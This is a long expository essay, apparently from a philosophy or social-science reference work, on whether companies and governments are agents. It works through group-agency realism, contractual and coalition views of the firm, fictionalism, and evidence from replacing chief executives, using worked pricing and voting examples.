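Organisation theorists have reached a similar view. King, Felin and Whetten (2010), in *Finding the Organization in Organizational Theory*, complain that their discipline is "a theory without a protagonist". Researchers portray organisations as collections of individuals, nodes in a network, members of a population or bundles of processes, but seldom as things that last and act. King and colleagues propose to treat the organisation as a social actor, assuming both intentionality, which is close to what the philosophers have in mind, and external attribution, which concerns how others see the organisation.

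French's charts and List and Pettit's votes leave out how outsiders treat an organisation. A bank lends to the company rather than to the finance director, and it expects repayment after the finance director has left. Being treated as an agent would be too weak a test of agency on its own, since a shell company with a letterbox and no staff can also sign a loan. But such treatment may help to produce intentionality, because managers have a practical reason to keep a company's positions consistent if customers, lenders and regulators all hold it to what it said last year.

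Pettit's account of commitment explains why outsiders can hold a company to its word so firmly. A person who fails to help after saying she intended to can offer the excuse that she misjudged her own feelings. A company whose authorised spokesperson has announced that it will honour a ten-year guarantee cannot say that it misread its own mind, because the announcement gave it that intention. It could still say that it had changed its mind, but Pettit thinks it can credibly give up that excuse too if it has enough to gain from a reputation for keeping promises.

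### Do good corporate agents have flat structures?

If a company can be an agent, it can presumably be a good or a bad one, and List and Pettit's book offers three tests. The test of knowledge is whether the structure leads the group to accurate judgments. The test of incentives is whether members have reason to report what they think and do their part. The test of control is whether members have control over their own affairs, which Paskalev explains as giving each of them the final say on certain matters that are their own concern. He finds this the weakest part of the book, because such protected spheres have been familiar since 1789 and too often fail to give guidance in practice.

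Kwok and Li (2026), in *Group Agency and Egalitarian Corporate Structure*, apply these tests to companies, drawing on research in sociology and organisation studies. They conclude that good corporate agents and egalitarian structures go together, and that the connection is not contingent. The knowledge test gives this some support, because a lone decision-maker often went wrong in the valve example. Incentives can support it too, because someone whose superior can sack him has a reason to withhold bad news. Control also supports it, because the more one person decides, the less others can decide for themselves.

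The claim that the link is not contingent seems too strong, though. Majority voting was more accurate than the chief executive only because the managers' mistakes were unconnected and she was no better informed than they were, and both conditions vary between companies. The most accurate arrangement relied on one engineer and one buyer, so it did not give everyone's judgment equal weight, though it did not need a boss either. Flat structures also have incentive problems, as the cookers manager's dishonest vote shows. And an army division that must decide within the hour whether to hold a bridge may do better with one officer's adequate judgment than with a better group judgment that arrives too late.

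### Rovane's stricter demand

In *Group Agency and Individualism*, Rovane (2014) argues that no change to a voting system will turn it into a group mind, because people who vote the same way often do so for different reasons, and those reasons will lead them to vote differently on the next question. Her main example is a philosophy department that votes on the requirements for its doctorate. Even if the members choose between whole packages of requirements that are each coherent, the department itself has no reason to give a student who asks why it requires a foreign language, and the director of graduate studies can only report that most of the staff voted for it, for various reasons.

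Rovane thinks a group becomes an agent when its members pool what they know and work out together what follows from it. She takes the Manhattan Project as a model. General Groves, the officer in charge, wanted to keep the teams of scientists apart for security. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the project, insisted that they share their results and told them not to come to joint meetings with conclusions to defend. Voting on the results would have been absurd. The scientists reasoned from a body of findings that none of them held in full, and some of them doubted parts of it.

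Rovane describes doing something similar at Columbia. She opposed any standard requirement beyond the dissertation, but in department meetings she helped to weigh how much proficiency in a language was worth the time it would take from philosophy. She concludes that this reasoning belonged to the department's point of view rather than her own, and that her own point of view shrank as a result.

In *Is group agency a social phenomenon?* (2017), Rovane argues that an agent is just a set of thoughts and actions that fall under a shared commitment to rational unity. People can create that unity across a whole human life, within part of one, or across several people, depending on the projects they take up. When a group achieves this unity, each member typically becomes the site of more than one agent. The exception is a group whose members would all reason in the same way, as Rousseau hoped citizens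 would when they considered the common good.

Few hierarchies would pass this test. If division managers come to meetings to win resources for their divisions, they are doing what Oppenheimer forbade. If the chief executive decides alone, the point of view is hers. Rovane uses her account as a standard, though she does not offer it as a realistic model for very large groups. The less a group works as the account describes, the weaker the grounds for calling it an agent. By this standard, a company of forty thousand people might contain some small group agents, such as a design team or a safety committee, without being one itself.

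List and Pettit have a good answer about reasons, since a company that votes on premises has reasons to report. For example, it bought the valves because they were safe and the price was right. Rovane partly accepts this, but says that such reasons can bind the group only if they also bear on its later decisions, and that a procedure ensuring this would be deliberation rather than voting. The straw-vote procedure seems to fit that description, because it checks each vote against earlier ones and makes members talk when votes clash. If Rovane would count it as deliberation, she and Pettit disagree less about how groups should decide than about what happens to the people in them.

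List and Pettit call it "little short of comic" to think of a person as an arena for several autonomous voices, in a note on a related suggestion by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. They hold that human beings are natural persons who remain whole agents whatever groups they join, and Pettit adds that the members of a group remain ultimately in charge of it.

Rovane's own examples seem to favour her critics. She took part in her department's deliberations because she thought it better that the department should exist and reason well, which sounds like one person's judgment about how to spend her time. Some of the Manhattan Project's scientists came to have political doubts about building an atomic bomb, and left. Rovane replies that a human being is not born with a single point of view and has to build one. Even so, the scientists who left were able to weigh their work for the group against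 everything else they cared about, and it is hard to see how they could have done so if the work and those other concerns had belonged to separate agents.

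## The view that there is no single agent, only people with separate aims

By Rovane's standard, a large company might contain a few small groups that count as agents. Some economists and philosophers go further and argue that the only agents in it are individual people, each with their own aims. One engineer may want a promotion, while another wants to get home by five. On this view, what outsiders call the company's behaviour is the result of people pursuing such aims under the rules and bargains that connect them.

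### The firm as a meeting point for contracts

In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) complained that economists treated the firm as a black box that somehow maximised profit, without explaining how people with conflicting aims could produce that result. They kept the assumption that individuals pursue their own interests as well as they can, but dropped it for the firm. They called the firm a legal fiction, an artificial construct that lets the law treat an organisation as an individual. In their view, it serves as a "nexus", or meeting point, for contracts with employees, lenders, suppliers and customers. They thought the same of universities, cities and the federal government of the United States.

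Having a common party to contract with greatly reduces the number of contracts people need. In a company with forty thousand employees and ten thousand suppliers, linking every one of them to every other would take about 1.25 billion contracts, but only fifty thousand are needed if each signs one with the company.

Jensen and Meckling thought it misleading to ask what a firm's objective should be, or whether it has social responsibilities, because such questions treat the firm as a person. They compared a firm's behaviour to that of a market, where many people's conflicting aims reach a balance. They noted that people rarely attribute intentions to the wheat market, and saw no better reason to attribute them to a firm.

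Their approach works best on conflicts between owners and managers. Suppose the furniture workshop's owner spends £1,000 of the business's money on a leather sofa for her office, which brings in no customers. If she owns the whole business, the sofa costs her £1,000. If she has sold three quarters of it to investors and still runs it, the sofa costs her only £250, so she is more likely to buy it. Investors can foresee this and will pay less for their shares, so she has a reason to offer them regular accounts, an outside auditor or a cap on her expenses in return for a better price.

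Jensen and Meckling could thus explain why managers volunteer for audits, and why some borrowers suggest that their lenders restrict them. They defined "agency costs", with "agent" in the economists' sense, as the sum of what owners spend on monitoring managers, what managers spend on reassuring owners, and the loss that remains because some of the managers' decisions still differ from what the owners would want. Someone who pictured the company as one profit-seeking mind would have no reason to expect any of this spending, since a single mind doesn't need to monitor or reassure itself.

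The legal fiction is harder to dismiss than Jensen and Meckling suggested. Gindis argues in *Legal Personhood and the Firm* that the party at the centre of a firm's contracts must be able to bear rights and duties, because otherwise everyone would still have to deal with everyone else. Jensen and Meckling held that rights and duties always belong to individuals in the end, which leaves it unclear who owes the bank when a listed company takes out a loan.

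Gindis thinks Jensen and Meckling need not have worried that calling a firm a person would credit it with a mind. A person in law is whatever can have rights and duties, a meaning that goes back to the actor's mask, which was also Hobbes's starting point. Early Roman law did not count slaves as persons, although they could think. A company can be a person even though it may not think. So a firm includes a legal person as well as individuals and their agreements, but that legal person does not have to be an agent. A company could own a factory and owe a debt while its staff pursued forty thousand different aims.

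Hill, in *Hidden Fallacies in the Agency Theory of the Corporation* (2025), questions agency theory's assumptions that all the dealings that make up a company are voluntary and that a company is only a network of private exchanges between people. Someone who lives downstream of a factory and drinks water it has polluted, for example, never agreed to any exchange. She also argues that concentrating on managers who cheat shareholders hides other conflicts, such as those among a start-up's investors. This last criticism tends to support the idea that a firm is a set of people with separate aims, since it identifies more aims that conflict.

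### Sales, production and finance

Richard Cyert and James March had already given a less tidy account in 1963, based on close studies of particular firms. They wrote, "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." They accepted that a small business such as the workshop may follow its owner's guidance, but thought a large firm was a coalition whose members include managers, workers, shareholders and suppliers. The members bargain over what the firm will try to do, and usually settle on goals for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit.

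In this account the coalition never ranks its goals or combines them into one. Each goal is a target that the people who care about it consider good enough. Targets change with experience, so a firm that keeps missing a sales target eventually lowers it. Managers deal with whichever target is in trouble at the time, and two goals can contradict each other for years because nobody considers them together.

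Suppose the listed company sells 2,000 heaters a month from April to September and 6,000 a month from October to March. Each costs £100 to make. The production staff want to make 4,000 every month to keep the machines and workers always busy. The finance staff want no more than £600,000 tied up in unsold heaters. The sales staff want no customer to wait. The year begins in April with an empty warehouse.

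| Period | What management attends to | Heaters made per month | Unsold heaters at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to July | steady work (production) | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| August and September | the £600,000 limit (finance) | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| October to December | steady work again (production) | 4,000 | 0 |
| January to March | waiting customers (sales) | 6,000 | 0 |

By the end of July the warehouse holds £800,000 worth of heaters. The finance director protests, and management cuts output. In January the warehouse is empty, the sales director protests, and the factory works overtime. It makes 6,000 extra heaters in three months, the same number it could have made in August and September if the machines had kept running.

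Each of these decisions makes sense given its goal, but together they are wasteful. If overtime adds £20 to the cost of a heater, the company spends an extra £120,000. Making 4,000 heaters every month would have avoided the overtime but required more stock, which would have cost about £22,000 to finance at 8 per cent interest. A single person who cared about profit and had all three sets of figures in April would have borrowed the money to hold the extra stock.

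This kind of contradiction does not prove that there is no agent. Someone who joins a gym in January and stops going in March is still one person. What the company does the following April seems to matter more. If the board sees the overtime bill and the company then raises its limit on unsold stock, it is correcting a clash between its aims as List and Pettit's group agents do, though more slowly. If the three departments simply take turns again, an observer will predict the company's behaviour better by following their disputes than by asking what the company wants.

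### The blockade of Cuba

Commentators on foreign policy also tend to write as if each government were one person making choices. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compares these commentators to someone watching a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. The watcher assumes that one player is moving the pieces according to a plan. After several games he might suspect that a loose alliance of organisations moves them, each following its own routine, or that several players with different aims bargain over each move.

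In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. After almost a week of secret discussion, President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of the island. Allison explains this decision with three models, which match the three guesses about the chess game.

His rational policy model treats the United States as a single player with goals and options. It could do nothing, protest through diplomats, invade, bomb the sites or stop ships carrying more weapons. The blockade was firmer than a protest, but it left the decision to start shooting to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. It also relied on the navy close to American shores, where the navy was strongest. The model explains well why a blockade was a reasonable choice.

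The organisational process model concerns the routines that produced the options. Kennedy was at first attracted to an air strike on the missiles alone. The air force would not guarantee that such a strike would destroy them all, and it proposed a much larger attack based on existing plans. It had also classified the missiles as mobile, which meant the Soviets might move them before the bombs fell. Civilian experts later worked out that moving them would take days, which made a small strike look far more promising, but by then the blockade was in place. The goals of the United States alone cannot explain why the air strike looked so poor when Kennedy was deciding.

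The bureaucratic politics model explains the blockade of Cuba through the positions of individual officials and the pressures on them. The military chiefs pressed for an attack. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, likened a surprise strike to Pearl Harbor, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued for the blockade. The president had warned publicly in September against putting offensive missiles in Cuba, and congressional elections were a few weeks away, so he could hardly do nothing. Support gathered behind the blockade, though it was not everyone's first choice.

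It is less clear that bargaining settled the matter. The president had appointed most of the civilians he was arguing with, decided who came to the meetings, and made the final choice. An official's post also did not always determine his opinion. McNamara and the military chiefs all belonged to the Department of Defense, but they wanted different things.

Archival evidence has weakened one of the best-known stories of officials ignoring a president. Writers on the Cuban missile crisis, including Allison, used to say that Kennedy had ordered obsolete American missiles out of Turkey before the crisis and was angry to find them still there. Historians who searched the declassified papers found no such order, but they did find an August 1962 memorandum asking what could be done to remove the missiles.

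Kennedy had also secretly recorded many of the meetings, and the tapes show that on 27 October he was more willing than most of his advisers to trade the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. That evening his brother privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be removed, and most of the advisers were not told. Kennedy thus decided the government's policy on the trade against the prevailing view of his advisers.

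Allison published a revised edition of his book on the Cuban missile crisis with Philip Zelikow in 1999. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, found that it did not explain the crisis and left some of the first edition's conceptual problems unsolved. Allison thought his other two models should supplement the model of the government as a single agent, not replace it. The blockade supports his view, since each model helps answer a somewhat different question about the same week.

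### Rupert's redundancy argument

Allison's air force and the heater company's finance department are groups too, so if people with different aims can't make up one agent, the finance department can't be one either. In *Against Group Cognitive States*, the philosopher Robert Rupert takes the argument down to the level of individuals. He starts from the principle that if a group has mental states, they must help to cause and explain something.

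Rupert imagines that Microsoft, intending to develop a new operating system, hires a woman called Sally. She gets a letter of offer, an office key and a salary. The members of a committee each voted to hire her, people in the personnel department passed messages to one another, and somebody sent the letter. Rupert thinks these people's thoughts, messages and actions leave nothing for an intention of Microsoft's to explain, and he tentatively concludes that Microsoft has no such intention.

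We can still say that Microsoft intends things, but this may be true only because of facts about its employees. Similarly, we can truthfully say that the average American family has 3.14 members, though no actual family does.

The cognitive scientists Robert Goldstone and Todd Gureckis object that this reasoning would also rule out individual minds. Sally's neurons presumably explain every movement she makes, so by the same argument her intention to take the job is redundant.

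Rupert replies that we have independent evidence for individual minds. We have some access to our own thoughts, and we predict other people's behaviour quite successfully by assuming that they have thoughts too. He puts more weight on a distinction between kinds of explanation. Neuroscience and psychology describe the world in different terms, and a single psychological pattern may correspond to a varied mix of neural ones, so we would lose something by giving up psychology. An explanation that appeals to the company's intentions uses the same psychological terms as one that appeals to its members' intentions, and only adds another mind.

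His best example is a flock of great tits. Each bird visits feeding sites roughly in proportion to the food it has found at each. If 80 per cent of the food is at one site and 20 per cent at another, about eighty birds in a hundred will go to the first. Adding up the individual birds' choices is enough to explain the flock's behaviour, even though the flock seems to have solved a problem in sharing out a resource.

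A company's decision cannot always be worked out from its members' views alone. In the gas valve example, we could not tell from what each manager thought about signing whether the company would sign, because that depended on the procedure. Rupert replies that people invent procedures, write them down, learn them and decide to follow them, so an account of the individuals includes the procedure.

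That answer works for any single decision, but it requires a new explanation whenever the staff change. If one committee member had been ill, someone else would have voted, and if the whole personnel department had resigned in the spring, its replacements would have sent much the same letter to someone much like Sally. A description of the company's hiring policy covers all these cases. Rupert gives a similar reason for keeping psychology, that one pattern can have many different underlying causes. He thinks this reason does not apply to groups, because a pattern that simply combines other patterns of the same kind needs no new level of explanation. So the disagreement is about whether an organisation combines its members' thoughts as simply as a flock combines its birds. Rupert leaves open the possibility that later evidence will favour group minds.

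### How large organisations come to know things

The philosopher Daniel Little examines how large organisations form beliefs and carry out plans. He has government in mind, and notes in *Organizations as open systems* (2019) that US government organisations range from a motor vehicle office with 40 employees to the Department of Defense with 861,000 civilian employees. He borrows the theory of strategic action fields, which describes an organisation as something like a social movement, in which people build coalitions around conflicting goals.

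In *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* (2019), Little contrasts how a government makes decisions with how a person thinks. A person facing a problem forms a view of it, considers what to do and does it. A government facing an international crisis collects assessments from intelligence officers, soldiers and trade specialists, who use different methods and notice different things. Someone then has to merge the assessments, while interested people inside and outside the government try to influence the result. The decision passes to officials who are only loosely connected to whoever made it and may have other priorities.

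He expects the result to be less consistent than a person's conduct, and less stable, because an organisation's goals can change quickly when power shifts between its parts. An organisation can also do one thing that undercuts another. The US surgeon general reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, and for the next forty years the federal government both warned people about cigarettes and supported tobacco prices for farmers. Health officials and agriculture officials were each doing their jobs, and enough members of Congress wanted both policies to continue.

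Little compares the problem with the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting system can guarantee consistent choices by a group of consistent voters. He suggests that no design can guarantee that a large organisation will be highly consistent either. The analogy does not prove this, and the problem in List and Pettit's theorem can be avoided by letting one person decide. Little's evidence is strongest for organisations so large that this solution fails in practice, because the person at the top cannot take in what all the parts are doing.

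He does not conclude that organisations are never agents. *Organizations as Actors* (2020) defends what he calls "bounded localistic organizational rationality", meaning that organisations' beliefs and actions are unified and consistent only to a limited degree. A tax office may pursue unpaid tax quite coherently within a government that has no coherent economic policy.

### Promises that outlive the people who made them

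In 2020 the United States government was still paying a pension for service in the Civil War, which ended in 1865. The daughter of a Union soldier who had become a father in his eighties received $73.13 a month until she died that year. By then, the politicians who first promised pensions to Union soldiers had been dead for generations.

Someone who sees only people with separate aims can explain each payment. The clerk sent the money because that was the clerk's job, and no politician had anything to gain by stopping it. None of them needed to care about the Civil War. These aims explain why people did their jobs as they found them, but not why the jobs together kept fulfilling the original promise while many people redesigned them over more than a century. Explaining that also requires the law, the files and the practice of telling each new official what the last one owed.

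Habit might explain a payment that continues because nobody stops it, and Pettit would see little more agency in that than in his sunflower. But in 1930 the government merged its pension bureau into a new Veterans Administration, and later it moved from paper records to computers. Each time, officials who had never met their predecessors found a new way to pay the same people. The easiest way to predict this is to suppose that the government had a lasting aim to pay its pensioners, and anyone who denies that it had aims needs another explanation that predicts it equally well.

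## The view that organisational agency is a useful fiction

The United States government is easier to predict if we suppose that it has a lasting aim to pay its pensioners. Someone can rely on such predictions and still doubt that a government has aims at all. Philosophers call this view fictionalism, or sometimes instrumentalism. *Collective Intentionality*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. When journalists write that the bank believes interest rates ought to stay low, a fictionalist considers the sentence useful but, strictly speaking, false.

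A price war shows why people find such sentences useful. Suppose the listed company has one rival in the heater market. Each sells 4,000 heaters a month at £150, and each heater costs £100 to make, so both earn £200,000 a month. If the rival cuts its price to £140 and the company does nothing, 2,000 customers switch and the rival earns £240,000. If the company matches the cut, nobody switches and both earn £160,000. The rival's sales manager therefore needs to know how the company would respond to a cut. She has never met its staff, so she asks what the company wants.

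### Friedman's defence of "as if"

Economists often defend this kind of shortcut with Milton Friedman's 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics". According to a later book of the same title, it is the most cited and most controversial work on method in twentieth-century economics. Critics had complained that real managers do not make the calculations that economic theory describes. Friedman replied that a theory's assumptions are never fully realistic, and that we should ask only whether its predictions are accurate enough for our purpose.

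The leaves on a tree tend to be denser on the sunny side. Friedman pointed out that we could predict this by supposing each leaf seeks as much sunlight as it can get, although leaves seek nothing and simply grow better in the light. Similarly, we can predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing he solves the equations of motion before each one. Friedman thought we could predict what firms do by supposing they know all their costs, know what customers would buy at every price, and choose whatever brings the highest expected profit.

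He gave two reasons to trust this supposition about firms. Firms that stray far from maximising profit tend to lose money and close, so the survivors behave much as if they had been maximising it. Economists had also applied the supposition to many problems without the results contradicting it, though he admitted that this record was hard to document. The first reason depends on competition, because a company whose rivals are equally badly run can survive for decades without coming close to the highest profit.

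Friedman's argument gives economists a reason not to ask whether a firm has a mind, a question he did not raise himself. But he insisted that a theory should include a statement of where it works. For example, the simplest formula for falling bodies ignores air resistance, so it is accurate enough for a ball dropped from a roof but useless for a feather.

### A correct prediction from an aim that nobody has

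Suppose the rival's sales manager decides that the heater company wants to deter price cuts. She expects it to match any cut within a week, and to go back to £150 as soon as her firm does. She therefore leaves her price alone, and she is right to, because the company would have responded as she expected.

But nobody at the company is trying to deter anyone. Its clerks follow a pricing manual that requires them to copy the rival's list price every Monday unless it falls below £110. A manager who has since retired wrote the manual because dealers kept phoning to ask for discounts. The clerks follow it because that is their job, and the sales director likes it because dealers have stopped phoning.

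The fictionalist can easily explain this case by saying that the company acts as if it wanted to deter its rival, which is all the sales manager needs to know. But her prediction would fail if the rival kept its price at £150 and offered free installation. The manual covers only list prices, so the clerks would do nothing while customers left, whereas a company that wanted to deter its rival would find some way to respond. If somebody noticed the lost sales and had the manual rewritten, the supposed aim would predict the company's behaviour in more situations, and attributing it to the company would be harder to dismiss as a lucky guess.

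### Dennett's stance and Tollefsen's conclusion

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the sales manager's method the intentional stance. We treat a system as rational, work out what it should believe given its situation and want given its purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Under the physical stance, we instead predict a system from what it is made of, which for a company would mean looking at its individual members.

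One could take the intentional stance towards almost anything. Dennett imagined crediting a lectern with the belief that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and a desire to stay there, which correctly predicts that it won't move. He denied that the lectern has beliefs because we already knew it would stay put. In his view, a system really has beliefs when the stance reliably gives us predictions we could not otherwise make, because there is nothing more to having beliefs than that.

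Tollefsen (2002), in *Collective intentionality and the social sciences*, argues on similar grounds that certain groups are literally agents with beliefs and aims. One of her examples is the Ford Motor Company. If petrol prices rise, we can suppose that Ford believes people will buy fewer large cars and wants to avoid losing money on them, and so predict that it will discount them.

In *Interpreting Organizations*, Tollefsen also requires an agent to have a rational point of view, from which it deliberates and which carries authority and responsibility. An observer being able to make sense of what the agent does is not enough. The heater company would fail this condition on deterrence, because nobody there has ever deliberated about it. It might pass if its directors met to discuss how to stop the rival cutting prices.

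Friedman and Tollefsen can therefore draw different conclusions from the same successful prediction. To decide who is right, we need to know whether the members' own aims could explain the company's behaviour just as well.

### Moen's strategic members

Lars Moen defends the view that group agency is a fiction in *Groups as fictional agents*. He accepts that the discursive dilemma rules out any fictionalism on which a group's beliefs are the sum of its members' beliefs, but he denies that the group therefore controls what it believes. Like List and Pettit, he would attribute a mind to a group only where nothing simpler explains what it does.

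Suppose the company drops its manual, and three directors have to decide whether to match a price cut. They agree to do so only if the cut will last and the company can afford to match it. The sales director thinks both are true. The finance director thinks the cut will last but the company cannot afford to match it, and the production director thinks the company can afford it but the cut will not last. Their opinions clash in the same way as the three managers' did over the gas valve.

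So if the directors vote honestly, the company matches the cut when they vote on the reasons, but not when they vote on the decision. List and Pettit take this difference as a sign of the group's autonomy.

Moen points out that people who know how the votes will fall need not vote honestly. A finance director who cares most about not matching can prevent it by voting against a reason she believes, as the cookers manager could have done to stop the valve contract. Or she may care most that the company accepts that the cut will last, perhaps because next year's budget depends on it. If the directors are voting on the decision, she can then vote to match, because a vote against matching would force the company to reject one of the reasons, which might be hers. The production director is in the same position with the other reason.

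| What the directors vote on | All vote honestly | Finance and production care most about the decision | Finance and production care most about their reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two reasons | Match | Don't match | Match |
| Whether to match | Don't match | Don't match | Match |

In the last two columns, the members' priorities determine the outcome, and the voting procedure makes no difference. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, shows that this also holds for a third procedure, which picks the consistent set of judgments closest to the members' own.

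The person who chooses the questions can also influence the outcome. If the finance director sets the agenda and opposes matching, she can put only that question to the vote. Opportunities for manipulation are common, because Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more possible outcomes, any reasonable voting procedure that does not give the decision to one person can be manipulated. Franz Dietrich and List later proved a similar result for judgments on connected claims.

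These theorems show that members can manipulate a vote, but not that they usually do. In his argument about agendas, Moen writes that we can understand the outcome as the agenda setter's construction "whichever way it goes". If the company matches the price, the finance director must have cared about her reason, and if it doesn't, she must have cared about the decision. This explanation fits both outcomes, so it can't predict either unless we find out in some other way what she cares about.

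Moen also argues that dishonest votes can make a group impossible to interpret as an agent. He imagines a political party whose three members all believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Two of them oppose cutting emissions, so they vote against this belief to keep the party from having a reason to act. The party then officially denies something that every member believes. Moen thinks nothing in the party's surroundings could explain this mistake, and that we have to look at the individual members to explain it. But people also talk themselves out of inconvenient facts, and we can often interpret them quite well. An observer who assumed that the party strongly wanted to avoid cutting emissions would probably not be surprised by its denial.

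### A group as synchronised individuals

Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, reaches a similar view from evolutionary anthropology. She draws on Michael Tomasello's account of how early humans learned to hunt together towards a common goal, each knowing the other's role. Much later, as groups grew too large for everyone to know everyone else, people began to rely on shared conventions. In Spiegel's view, a sentence such as "Russia is the aggressor" is shorthand for many individuals who have synchronised their behaviour in this way, and no further agent exists.

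This account explains how thousands of strangers can work together without a group mind. But it doesn't refute List and Pettit, because their claim is about what we need in order to explain a group's behaviour, not what the group is made of.

### Pettit on three kinds of fiction

Pettit had already argued against fictionalism in 2014, before Moen published these papers. He distinguished three versions of it.

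If group agency is an expressive fiction, talk of it is a metaphor. Saying that the heater company thinks the price cut will last is shorthand for saying that its directors do. Pettit accepts this view of the bond market and the electorate but rejects it for organised groups because of the discursive dilemma.

In the pragmatic version of this view, the mind we attribute to a company is really that of its representative, and speaking of the company gives the representative's decisions more weight or legitimacy. Pettit attributes this version to Hobbes, and thinks the discursive dilemma also refutes it when the representative is an assembly.

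The theoretical version of this view treats a company's agency as a modelling device that a fuller theory of individuals could do without. For example, scholars who model two rival states as rational players usually don't think that countries have beliefs. Pettit replies with Dennett's argument that if the model reliably works, the group really is an agent.

The first two replies succeed against older fictionalists such as Quinton, and Moen largely concedes them. But they do not apply to a company whose chief executive decides everything alone. Moen thinks talk of such a company's will obviously refers to the chief executive's will, and Pettit comes close to agreeing.

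Pettit's third reply does not answer Moen's main argument. Moen accepts that we can often predict a group's behaviour by treating it as an agent, but he says this is not enough to show that the group is an agent if the members' aims explain the same behaviour. List and Pettit, like Rupert's critics, would compare the members to the neurons that produce a person's behaviour. Moen replies that neurons, unlike directors, do not have aims or try to outwit one another. This difference is real, and it explains how a group can go wrong in ways a brain can't. But it matters only where members do try to outwit one another, and the clerks copying prices are not voting strategically, nor are directors who say what they think.

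Another common objection is that suing tobacco companies over their conduct seems to presuppose that they literally have beliefs and intentions. Moen argues only that treating groups as agents does not help us predict or explain what they do. He does not deny that we may be right to hold some of them responsible.

### When two departments pull apart

Suppose now that the heater company's sales department sets the price and earns a bonus for each heater sold, while its finance department sets the factory's output and is responsible for the profit on each heater. The rival cuts its price to £140 and keeps it there. The sales department cuts the company's price to £130. The finance department sees the profit on each heater fall from £50 to £30 and cuts output to 3,000 a month.

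| The company's response | Price | Heaters sold | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its price | £150 | 2,000 | £100,000 |
| Match the cut | £140 | 4,000 | £160,000 |
| Undercut the rival and make more heaters | £130 | 6,000 | £180,000 |
| What the two departments do | £130 | 3,000 | £90,000 |

The rival's sales manager could not have predicted this by attributing any single aim to the company. A company that wanted profit or customers would have made more heaters, and one that wanted a high profit on each heater would not have cut its price. She could have predicted it if she had known about the bonus and the finance department's target.

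*Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case at a large American airline, using the airline's own data and internal models. The network planning, pricing and revenue management departments each supplied inputs to a standard rule for pricing seats. The researchers found that a model of the airline as a single decision-maker did not fit its prices well, but that they could make sense of the prices by modelling what each department did.

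An earlier summary of *Organizational Structure and Pricing* reports that the airline used persistently biased forecasts and that each team failed to allow properly for the biases the others introduced. Correcting one team's biases alone would have made little difference to the market. This counts against Friedman's view that competition leaves only firms that behave like maximisers, since the airline was large and had sophisticated pricing tools. Hortacsu and colleagues also simulated the prices that a rational, unified airline would have charged, and found that overall welfare would have been lower at those prices.

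A realist can accept all of this. If treating the airline as one agent predicts its fares poorly, Dennett's test gives no reason to call it an agent in that respect, and it makes sense to look at its departments instead. The airline might still respond coherently to a strike or a merger offer.

### What would tell the two sides apart

A fictionalist of Friedman's kind and a realist who attribute the same aims to a firm will predict the same prices, so observing prices cannot settle their disagreement. Moen's disagreement with List and Pettit is more testable. An experiment could use several boards whose members' opinions are known and vary only whether they vote on the reasons or on the decision. If decisions changed with the procedure, that would support List and Pettit; if they stayed the same because members adjusted their votes, that would support Moen.

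Moen accepts that if members simply preferred to vote honestly, we would need to treat the group as an agent to understand it. List and Pettit suggest that groups could encourage honesty if members approved of honest voting and disapproved of manipulation. Moen doubts this would work, because members would have to know one another's real opinions, and those who got the result they wanted from a dishonest vote would have little reason to disapprove of it. His committees are invented, though, so they are not evidence of how often real boards vote honestly. Where a chief executive sets the price alone, there is no vote to rearrange, and the nearest equivalent is to see what the company does when someone else replaces her.

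## Whose aims the organisation pursues: evidence from replacing the head

Suppose the workshop's owner retires and sells the business to someone who prefers plastic. A year later the same eight employees are making plastic chairs. When the listed company's chief executive retires, the company will probably go on selling cookers, boilers and heaters to much the same customers.

The four views of organisations differ first on whose aims an organisation pursues, and the most direct test is to replace the head. If the organisation is an extension of its head, a new head with different aims should change most of what it does. If it behaves much the same under the new head, it may have aims of its own, or it may be carrying on out of habit.

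An organisation's habits are hard to tell from its aims until something goes wrong. If a practice continues under a new chief executive because nobody has stopped it, habit is enough to explain it, as with the Civil War pensions. But if the usual method breaks down and the staff find another way to get the same result before she has heard of the problem, the company seems to be pursuing an old aim that did not come from her.

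The old aim might also belong to particular people who stay when the chief executive is replaced, such as the directors or a large shareholder. In that case, replacing her shows only that the aim was not hers.

### What blurs the test

Boards do not pick chief executives at random. If the heater company is doing well, the directors will probably look for a successor who wants to run it as it is. If nothing changes after the appointment, that could be because the company has its own aims, or because the new head has the same aims as the old one.

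Heads also take on the aims of the organisations they rise through. *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades* (Quigley and Hambrick, 2015) describes the American chief executives of the 1950s as people who nearly always got the job after decades in the same firm. A chief executive who has sold heaters for thirty years may sincerely want to sell more heaters. She then shares the company's aims, so her wishes cannot show us where those aims came from. To find out, we would need to know what the company would have done under someone who wanted something else.

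Other appointments make the head look more important than she is. Boards often replace a chief executive after bad results, or because they already want a new direction. Suppose the heater company has two terrible years, and the directors decide to close the boiler division and then hire a new chief executive to do it. Profits recover, but some of the recovery would have come anyway, because unusually bad years tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Anyone who compares the years before and after her appointment will credit her with the whole recovery.

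### Dividing up the differences in profit

Much of the research on chief executives examines companies' profits rather than what companies do. Since 1972, researchers have estimated how much of the variation in profit goes along with differences in who is in charge, usually by a method called variance decomposition. They call this share the "CEO effect".

Researchers start with the yearly profits of many companies, usually measured as return on assets, which is profit as a percentage of what the company owns. They calculate the variance of these figures, which is their average squared distance from the overall mean, and work out how much of it the calendar year accounts for, since some years are good for everyone. They then add the industry, the company and finally the chief executive, and credit each with the extra variance it explains. In a typical American sample from 2007, the year accounted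 for 3.6 per cent of the variance, the industry for 11.8, the company for 19.1 and the chief executive for 13.4. The other 52.1 per cent remained unexplained.

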